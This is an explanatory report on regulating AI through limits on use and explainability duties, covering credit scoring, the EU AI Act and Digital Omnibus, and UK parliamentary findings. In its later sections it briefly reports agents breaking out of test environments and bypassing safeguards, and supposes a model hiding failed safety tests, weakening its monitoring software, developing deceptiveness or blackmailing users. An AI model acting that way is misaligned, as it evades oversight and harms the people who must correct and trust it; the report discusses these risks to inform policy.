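# Regulating AI through limits on use and explainability requirements

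## What limits on use and explainability requirements are

Limits on use and explainability requirements are two kinds of legal rule for artificial intelligence (AI). A limit on use bans an application of AI or attaches conditions to it, regardless of the underlying model. An explainability requirement obliges an organisation to explain its AI system's output, usually to the person it concerns or to a regulator. Both kinds of rule are best suited to cases where AI helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. People disagree about how much protection these rules give.

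### One bank, two models

Suppose a bank can score applicants for personal loans in one of two ways. One is a points table with three inputs. The bank looks up the applicant's details in the table, adds the points and lends to anyone who reaches 60 out of 100. The numbers are invented, as is Dana, the applicant in the last column.

| Input | Best band | Middle band | Worst band | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
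| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 40 | one: 20 | two or more: 0 | one: 20 |
| Share of income that goes to existing debts | under 20%: 35 | 20% to 40%: 20 | over 40%: 5 | 30%: 20 |
| Time with present employer | five years or more: 25 | two to under five years: 15 | under two years: 5 | one year: 5 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 10 | 45 |

Dana has 45 points and the bank turns her down. Anyone with the table can see why, and what would have changed the result. She would have had 65 points without the missed payment, exactly 60 with debts below 20 per cent of her income, and only 55 with a second year in her job.

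The bank's other option is a model that uses 300 facts about each applicant to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. The bank lends if the estimate is below 8 per cent, and Dana's is 11 per cent. This model predicts defaults somewhat better than the table does, so the bank would lose less money with it and could lend to some reliable people whom the table rejects. But nobody at the bank can tell, by looking at the model, how it got 11 per cent from the 300 facts about Dana.

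On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency, which holds data on more than 68 million people, switched to a points table. The old method drew on about 250 pieces of data and the new one uses twelve criteria, according to Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA adds up the points for each criterion to get a score between 100 and 999. For payment defaults, it gives 264 points to a person who has none, 100 to a person who has just settled one, 135 a year after the settlement and 152 from two years on. It calculates no score while a default is still open.

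SCHUFA maintains that the shorter score still predicts well, and cites tests by its corporate customers. Consumers can understand how a points table adds up and still object to how it awards points. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although their finances had not changed, and one of them found the new score neither transparent nor justified.

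Other banks use more complex models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. These banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, and they reported better accuracy and lower default rates. A few did not seem to fully understand how some of their models reached their results. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Staff at these banks still make most lending decisions with the model's help, though ECB Banking Supervision (2025) notes that decisions on small retail loans are sometimes automated.

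### What the law could do for Dana

Lawmakers could restrict the scoring itself. They could forbid banks from refusing anyone based on a score alone, or allow automated scoring only if the bank has tested the model for errors and bias and an employee reviews each refusal. These rules are limits on use, and in principle they cover both the points table and the complex model, because they depend on what the bank is doing rather than the mathematics it uses. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which the Act allows only under conditions.

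In practice the mathematics can still matter, because the AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. Lenders often score applicants with logistic regression, an old statistical method that fits one weight to each input and is easily turned into a points table. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) interpreted the European Commission's guidance as suggesting that such methods could fall outside the Act altogether. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers any logistic regression that helps to decide about people. Singh and colleagues (November 2025) found the point unclear. Dana's bank might therefore avoid the conditions on high-risk scoring just by choosing the points table.

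Lawmakers could also require the bank to tell Dana why it refused her, as US credit law already does, without restricting how it scores applicants. If the bank uses the table, it can comply by sending her three rows of numbers. If it uses the complex model, it needs another method to produce reasons, and the requirement is only as useful as that method. A stricter legislature might bar the bank from lending with any model it cannot interpret, which would turn the duty to explain into a restriction on which models the bank may choose.

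### Explainability and interpretability

Laws and policy papers mostly use the word "explainability", while researchers more often write "interpretability". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, distinguishes the two. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why the model recommended refusing Dana. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it got from Dana's data to 11 per cent. An interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse is not always true. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor may well find a given model explainable or interpretable to a certain extent.

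NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same two words the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. The reasoning comes from psychology. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, which is what the driver needs, is that the car should go to a mechanic.

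Broniatowski adds that many computer scientists treat the words as synonyms, and Singh and colleagues found that banks also disagree about what explainability means. A statute that demands "explainable" lending models could therefore require Dana's bank to disclose how its model works, or only to give her a reason she can understand, depending on which definition the court adopts.

The rest of this report uses "interpretability" and "explainability" roughly as the BIS does. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) defines them similarly. Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is how far somebody can account for a model's output to a person, with or without understanding those workings. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how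 it reaches each output, as with the points table. An opaque model, often called a black box, is one whose workings people cannot follow even with full access to it. An interpretable model can still be secret, as when a bank does not disclose its points table.

Opaque models can be given post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Two forms are common. A feature attribution states how much each input contributed to the output. Dana's might start from the average applicant's estimated risk of 5 per cent and add three percentage points for her debts, two for the missed payment and one for everything else, which makes 11 per cent. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. If Dana's debts had taken 22 per cent of her income instead of 30, her estimated risk would have fallen below 8 per cent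 and she would have had the loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better than technical accounts. They also distinguish these local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which describe a model's general behaviour and interest developers and regulators more than customers.

A second piece of software produced both of the bank's statements, typically by changing the model's inputs and recording the output, not by reading the model itself. The faithfulness of an explanation is how well it matches what the model actually did. An explanation can be clear and persuasive but have low faithfulness.

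### Why some models are hard to read

A developer builds a modern prediction model by training it on past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the developer starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a bank's records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The model makes an estimate for each borrower, and a training program compares it with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the estimates become good. The developer then tests the model on loans that were not used in training, and its performance is how well it predicts their outcomes.

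Most of today's leading AI is built on neural networks, which consist of many small processing units arranged in layers. The weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer turns the data into something more abstract than the layer before it. In a network for images, early layers may detect edges and later ones faces. The training process finds these patterns without anyone specifying them.

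Full access to a network's weights therefore does little to explain its decisions. Every number in Dana's points table has a label, but a network usually has no single weight that stands for "debts". Her debts feed into many units at once, each unit mixes them with other inputs, and the effect of any one weight depends on the values of the rest. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider it impossible, even in a network with thousands of parameters, to attribute the output conclusively to combinations of the inputs. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters. Reading them out at one per second would take about 5,500 years and would not show why the model produces a given output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that puts the limit of human understanding at about seven rules.

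Models other than neural networks can also be too complex for people to follow. A single decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and anybody can trace a path through it. Lenders who want more accuracy often combine hundreds of trees, and a loan officer cannot trace how the combination reaches a result. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site, lists single trees among the interpretable models and random forests, which consist of many trees, among those that need post hoc explanation.

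### General-purpose models, developers and deployers

Unlike the bank's default model, which does one thing, a general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. Large language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, are the main example. The same model could summarise Dana's application, draft her refusal letter, and find a bug in the bank's website. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the same features: "significant generality", competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and the possibility of integration into other systems.

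Language models are harder to explain than a default model, only partly because of their size. They choose each fragment of text partly by a random draw among the likely candidates, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, so the same question can get different answers. Many also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text reads like an explanation, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

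General-purpose models also divide responsibility between the developer, which builds a model or AI system, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. (The AI Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that also covers a company that has somebody else build a system and then sells it under its own name.) A bank that trains its own default model, as most of the 13 banks in the European workshops did, is both developer and deployer. A bank that rents a language model is only the deployer, and it has to answer Dana's questions about a model that another company built. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

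### Three kinds of risk

People who call for safer AI have different fears. Dana's case illustrates one of them, wrong or unfair decisions about individuals. The record of her missed payment may be false, or one of the 300 inputs may disadvantage people of her age or origin. Her case involves an identifiable decision, an organisation that made it and a person with a reason to complain.

Deliberate misuse is different because the offender won't follow the rules for deployers, and the victim has no use for a written explanation of a decision. Bengio and colleagues discuss the use of capable models for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

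Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This can happen without any deployer choosing a harmful use. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence was published before December 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

Different groups of experts study these dangers, which partly explains why they don't engage with each other's concerns. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered. The banking papers barely mention weapons or loss of control.

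### Where the positions part

Some people want the law to regulate how AI is used because, they argue, any harm to Dana comes from how the bank lends. Their opponents reply that rules for banks and employers leave the developer of a general-purpose model free to build and release something dangerous, so the law must also cover developers. Much of the disagreement is about which of the three risks a limit on use can address.

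Supporters of a duty to explain want the bank to give Dana reasons for refusing her, whichever model it uses. They have to show that an explanation such as "three percentage points for your debts" is true of the model, not just plausible. They also have to show that she can use it, for example to correct a false record, contest the refusal or improve her chances next time. An explanation may be true without being useful to her, and she may believe a false one is useful.

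Researchers who distrust post hoc explanations tend to go further and conclude that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models. Following that rule would sacrifice little accuracy if the points table predicts nearly as well as the opaque model, but much more if it does not. The OECD site's essay presents a trade-off between performance and interpretability as a given, whereas Garouani and colleagues report that one side of the debate considers it uncommon in practice. Others would let the bank use the opaque model without any explanation, provided that tests show it makes fewer mistakes about people like Dana than the points table does.

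## The case for regulating uses, not models

The argument for limits on use starts from how the law treats other tools. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, a court punishes the attacker, and no special law tells manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, draws this comparison and wants legislators to treat AI the same way. He argues that a bank that uses a model to discriminate should be held responsible for the discrimination, and the company that trained the model should be free to build it. Perault wrote the essay for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would gain from light rules on developers. However, university researchers defend some of the same premises, and each can be tested separately.

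### Harm depends on the use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their essay, Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, uses phishing as its main example. A phishing email tricks people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, but it may contain only a deadline reminder and a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A developer could therefore prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

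Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's developer cannot separate harmful uses from harmless ones, because the same output can serve both. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary synthetic biology, and a propagandist can request an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, where the attacks arrive.

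An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument about testing before release. A regulator who certifies an AI agent cannot foresee every setting where it will operate, or what it might do with tools that don't exist yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they accept is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they think developers should train models to refuse requests for it. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues more generally that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

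The premise is also weaker for AI agents than for the chatbots of early 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake web page and collects the passwords has context that a chatbot writing only the email lacked, so its developer has a better chance of training it to recognise the crime.

### Existing law already covers much of the conduct

Perault also argues that the laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trading make no exception for AI. Prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information, but neither requires a law about how to build models. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Congress passed it long before hospitals commonly used algorithms, and it still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

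A newer example is the ban on fake product reviews by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews Take the Right Approach to Regulating AI*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises the FTC for not pursuing the makers of AI models. Its author doubts that any safeguard could tell a spammer from a customer who wants help with a genuine review.

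Existing law has gaps, though, so "enforce the laws we have" will sometimes be the wrong advice. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, pointed out that EU rules on sexual deepfakes dealt mainly with how platforms spread the images. They wanted the law to ban making them as well. Perault's position is compatible with such a ban, since he accepts new laws that address a demonstrated risk and whose benefits exceed their costs.

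### Rules on development may burden small firms and speech

Perault also argues that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law about model development. If start-ups give up, consumers have fewer models to choose from. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who co-founded the non-profit fast.ai, similarly argues that if the maker of a general-purpose tool is liable for everything people do with it, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools (quoted in Willison, 2024). Instead, Howard would regulate the use of AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

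How far this holds depends on how legislators draft the rule. They can spare small developers by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, although Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual threshold, 10^26 operations, rather arbitrary. Rules on use can burden small firms too, because many more companies use AI than build large models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act after legislators found the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Among other relief measures, they let all small and medium-sized developers use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act had reserved for the very smallest.

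In the United States, a law that required a licence before a researcher could publish a model might face a constitutional challenge on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether the ruling extends to a model's weights, which people cannot read the way they read code.

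Concern for free speech is not a clear reason to prefer rules on AI use to rules on AI development. *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, from the free-market think tank R Street, criticises Colorado's SB 205 and similar bills, which regulate how people use AI.

The distinction between use and development is also part of the dispute over which level of government should regulate AI. The White House's March 2026 framework would bar states from regulating model development, but it cannot bind them without an act of Congress.

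Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety depends on context, but they disagree with Perault that the law should leave developers alone. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the social costs, since developers profit from the benefits, but they concede that no legal tool yet makes developers do so.

### How the EU AI Act regulates uses

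The EU AI Act is the most developed attempt to regulate AI by use, but it also regulates some models directly. According to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and the Parliament and the member states later added the chapter on general-purpose models. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers that addition inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

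Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act sorts uses into four tiers. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fines for banned practices and for failing to mark AI-generated content. Breaches of the high-risk rules carry the lower of these two maximum fines.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | social scoring; inferring workers' emotions | nobody may sell or use AI for them | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
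| High-risk uses (Annex III) | credit scoring; ranking job applicants | allowed under conditions | €15 million or 3% |
| Uses with a transparency duty (Article 50) | chatbots; AI-generated text and images | the developer or deployer must disclose or mark the AI's involvement | €15 million or 3% |
| Other uses | spam filters | no specific conditions | none specific to the use |

The higher of the two figures is the limit for large companies, and the lower one for small companies.

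Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts can also be high-risk, under a separate rule. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document the system, keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

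Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, paragraph 3, a system in these eight areas is not high-risk, and so is exempt from the conditions, if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, spot patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, registers the system and records its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

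### One language model, three uses

Suppose Dana's bank, which scored her loan application in the previous section, rents access to a large language model from another company. The model's weights stay the same throughout this example.

The bank first uses the model to draft emails to customers, a use that is neither banned nor high-risk. The bank must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the system's supplier must mark generated text in machine-readable form, with an exception for ordinary editing help. Otherwise, the bank can use the drafts much as it likes, subject to the same consumer law as emails its staff write themselves.

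Next, the personnel department gives the model 600 CVs and asks it for the best 20. Annex III covers hiring, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, according to the wording quoted in *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a guide by the compliance vendor Glacis. The reason, given in recital 57 of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy), is that such systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, older people or people with disabilities.

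The bank could not use the Article 6(3) exemption by calling the ranking a preparatory task. To rank applicants, the model evaluates personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work, which is profiling. If the model only converted the CVs to a common layout, the exemption might apply.

Finally, the bank uses the model to monitor its call-centre workers' calls and flag who sounds angry or tired of the job. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Testing, documentation and human review cannot make this use legal. Inferring customers' emotions from the same calls would be high-risk rather than banned, because the ban covers only work and education.

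The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. If the model searched workers' written messages for signs of discontent, the ban would probably not apply. That use would probably still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

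Most of the conditions on the hiring tool do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | the original bans, including the ban on inferring workers' emotions |
| 2 December 2026 | the bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
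| 2 December 2027 | conditions on high-risk uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | conditions on high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The dates in the table had not changed as of early December 2026. An applicant whom the bank's model ranks 21st this month can rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the Act's conditions for hiring systems.

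Some later applicants will not be able to rely on these conditions either. A system already on the market before the starting date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explicitly allows a developer to keep selling units of an unchanged system. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can therefore avoid conditions that would bind a competitor a month later, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

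### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus delayed the conditions on high-risk uses but added two bans. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an online guide, describes this as the first expansion of Article 5 since the Act's adoption. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

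For deployers, this is a simple limit on use. They break the law if they deliberately use an AI system to make such material, even if the system is lawful and they have to get around its safeguards, but not if they produce such an image accidentally.

The part about developers is harder to classify. A company may not put a system on the market if making such material is its intended purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The Omnibus suggests safeguards such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. The first two change how the developer builds the model. The preamble to the European Union's regulation says that developers may still develop the technical capability, and the ban begins when they put a system on the market or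 into service. Still, it is difficult to describe this as a rule only on use.

Intimate images raise the same problem as phishing emails, because a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed these images as an exception to their argument, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out the problem. The only way to refuse every non-consensual image is to refuse all nudity. They think many developers are right to do this, whereas refusing to write any email would be absurd. For systems intended to make intimate images, the Omnibus allows developers to arrange for users to provide reliable proof of consent instead.

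Enforcement has barely begun. On 3 December, one day into the ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge regulators, but the ban does not take websites offline by itself. Regulators still have to find the operators or block access to their sites.

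### Whether categories of use are too broad

Some critics of the AI Act think it regulates the wrong thing even though it focuses on uses. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made this argument in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model that guessed a researcher's emotional state through a phone camera. Ball asked whether the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work now made ChatGPT unlawful in European offices. People may lawfully infer a colleague's mood from their face, so Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid a machine from doing the same.

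Ball distinguished three approaches that people often confuse. Regulators can approve models, write rules for each expected use of AI, or regulate conduct regardless of the technology involved, so that the law treats fraud the same way whatever tool the fraudster used. Ball preferred the third. Perault's essay has "use" in its title but also mostly defends the third approach, since it relies on existing laws against harmful acts. Howard's proposal for rules on high-risk applications is closer to the EU's approach.

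Ball was answering Samuel Hammond, an economist who had argued that rules based on use or risk often reach much further than rules for a specific technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed with Hammond and warned that rules on use would require regulators to check everyone's use of everything, whereas the laboratory that makes a model could deal with rules on the model itself. Ball thought they had confused use with conduct. One of the people his essay criticised replied below it, accepting the distinction but pointing out that Ball had confirmed how broad the EU's rules were.

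The Act is narrower than Ball's question implies. It forbids inferring emotions at work, but not having a model that could do so. The preamble gives two reasons for treating software differently from an observant colleague. The science behind emotion recognition is weak, and employers have power over the people they monitor. Scale is another difference, because software can grade every clerk on every call, while a manager may notice that one clerk sounds upset.

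Hiring is a better test of conduct rules. Discrimination against job applicants is already illegal, so on Ball's view the bank needs no special rule for its ranking tool. But the person ranked 21st does not see the other 599 CVs and has little reason to suspect bias, so discrimination could go undetected and unprosecuted. Conditions such as testing and record-keeping before use give regulators something to inspect, but they also create paperwork for employers whose tools are fair. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how often the tools are biased and how well the tests reveal it.

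Ball later doubted that either models or uses were the right target for regulating the most advanced AI. In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as companies instead.

### Whether companies can tell which rules apply

A limit on use requires someone to decide what a system is for, which is difficult with a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base this decision on everything the developer publishes about the system, from contracts to advertising. If this material presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Terms of service that forbid use in hiring are not enough if the company's advertising shows a recruiter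 using the product. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, warns that inconsistent documents could make a company's system high-risk by accident.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft in May. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Omnibus also rewrites the Act's definition of a "safety component" because the old one was unclear and could have classified too many systems as high-risk.

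Defenders of the Act can reply that uncertainty shrinks with practice. The European Commission offers worked examples and a help desk, and can add or remove high-risk uses as the technology changes. A more serious weakness is that developers classify their own systems and save money by classifying them as exempt. The public register partly corrects this, since regulators can use it to see which companies have claimed an exemption, but the Omnibus reduced the information those companies must put in it.

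Computing power is a poor indicator of whether a hiring tool is fair, although a rule based on it would be easier to apply because developers can measure computation but not purpose. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that legislators use such technical proxies sparingly and examine the whole chain of risk in a given use, including the institutions around the AI system.

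### Whether deployers can comply

Limits on use can also put duties on companies that did not build the system and know little about it. Suppose the supplier of the bank's language model sells it as a writing assistant and consistently excludes hiring from its permitted uses. If the bank uses the model to rank job applicants anyway, it changes the intended purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 of the Act treats the bank as the developer of a high-risk system. The bank must then document and test a system that its own staff may only partly understand.

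The Omnibus gives companies in this position some help. The original supplier must cooperate with the new legal developer, provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Suppliers that refuse can be fined up to the same maximum as for other breaches of the high-risk rules. But these duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

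This exception is fair to a supplier that never wanted its model used in a personnel department, but it gives the bank the least help in the case described above. The supplier also has a reason to exclude high-risk uses in all its documents, since it then avoids both the conditions on high-risk systems and the duty to assist.

The Act gives a bank good reason to buy its hiring tool from a company that accepts the developer's duties. If the bank uses the general-purpose model instead, it can still run some tests, such as submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex or age and comparing the rankings. But it cannot inspect the training data or retrain a model that it only rents, so if the rankings are biased, its only remedy may be to stop using the model for hiring.

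## The case that limits on use are not enough

Only the developer can retrain the language model that Dana's bank rents. Critics who want the law to also bind developers see this as one example of why limits on use are not enough. Such limits come too late if a model becomes dangerous during training, and criminals ignore them.

### Five harms

How much a limit on use can do varies a lot from one harm to another.

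| Harm | What a limit on use can do | When it takes effect | What the developer could do earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | require testing, records and human oversight | before the employer uses the tool | check the training data and correct the model |
| A pupil makes fake nude images of a classmate | forbid making and sharing them | when somebody makes an image | train the model to refuse; filter its output |
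| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers | add another offence to the charge | after the attack, if the police find the attacker | refuse the requests; close the account |
| A company uses an unreleased model to build its successor | very little, as there is no product or customer | perhaps never | test and contain the model before using it |
| A model escapes its operators' control | very little, as nobody chose a harmful use | perhaps never | look for dangerous behaviour during training |

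Limits on use work best against biased hiring, because the authorities can find the employer and the employer knows what the job requires. The employer can use that knowledge to choose among competing measures of fairness. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them mutually exclusive. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot choose the right one for every employer that might use it.

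Laws against fake nude images mostly take effect after the harm has begun. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states prohibit such images when the person shown has not consented, and that a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires platforms to remove them when notified. These laws can deter people and limit how far an image spreads, but a classmate may see it before the platform removes it. The EU's ban on nudification apps therefore also requires safeguards from developers.

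Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a serious crime, so a ban on using AI to do it would add little. The attacker may also live in a country that will not hand over suspects. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the attacker's requests and may be able to block them before the hospital notices anything.

The fourth harm can arise entirely inside an AI company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. If a model doing this work has an unnoticed flaw, such as a tendency to hide failed safety tests, it could pass the flaw on to its successor or weaken the software that monitors it. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that rules on products miss this kind of internal deployment. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts research and development on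 a model before it goes on the market.

Loss of control could start inside a company or with a released model that a customer is using for an ordinary task. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a dangerous trait such as deceptiveness would develop during training and that users could rarely detect it. Users might even be the victims, for instance if a model blackmailed them, so relying on rules for users would make little sense.

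AI agents have already got past some limits that people set for them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) reported in *Guardrails for growth* that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Nothing it described amounts to a permanent loss of control.

### Gaps before, during and after deployment

The United Kingdom has roughly the arrangement that Perault recommends for the United States. It has no general AI statute and relies on existing laws and at least 13 regulators, none of them dedicated to AI (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that this arrangement does not protect people. The committee, whose members come from both Houses and several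 parties, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions.

The committee found gaps at each stage of a system's life. Before deployment, UK regulators have no power to test an AI system or block its release. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only if their developers cooperate. During deployment, people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and an opaque system makes it hard to trace the cause of a harm. An employee who nominally checks each decision may not provide meaningful oversight. After a harm occurs, it is often unclear who is liable, and the same fault may already have harmed many people.

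The committee also objected to who carries the responsibility. Large developers can pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and money and are worse placed to find the risks. A summary published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for prior approval of high-risk systems and for due diligence duties on everyone in the supply chain, graded by their role and the gravity of the risk.

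One recommendation goes much further than the EU AI Act. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee would prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. The ban would apply before anyone used such a system, but regulators would need some way to recognise one before it was finished.

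The committee's main examples concern deployed systems, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline. These examples are good evidence that deployers cannot carry all the responsibility, but weaker evidence about loss of control. The business committee dealt more directly with the most capable models. The ten gaps it identified include insufficient controls on training and internal deployment, and no power to halt deployment.

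Neither committee can make law. The government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill when the human rights committee reported. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, notes that the government's deadline to answer the committee has passed without any commitments.

### Rules on models

A law that regulates AI developers has to define which ones it covers. One method is to measure their models, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million of computing to train. The bill would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500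 million.

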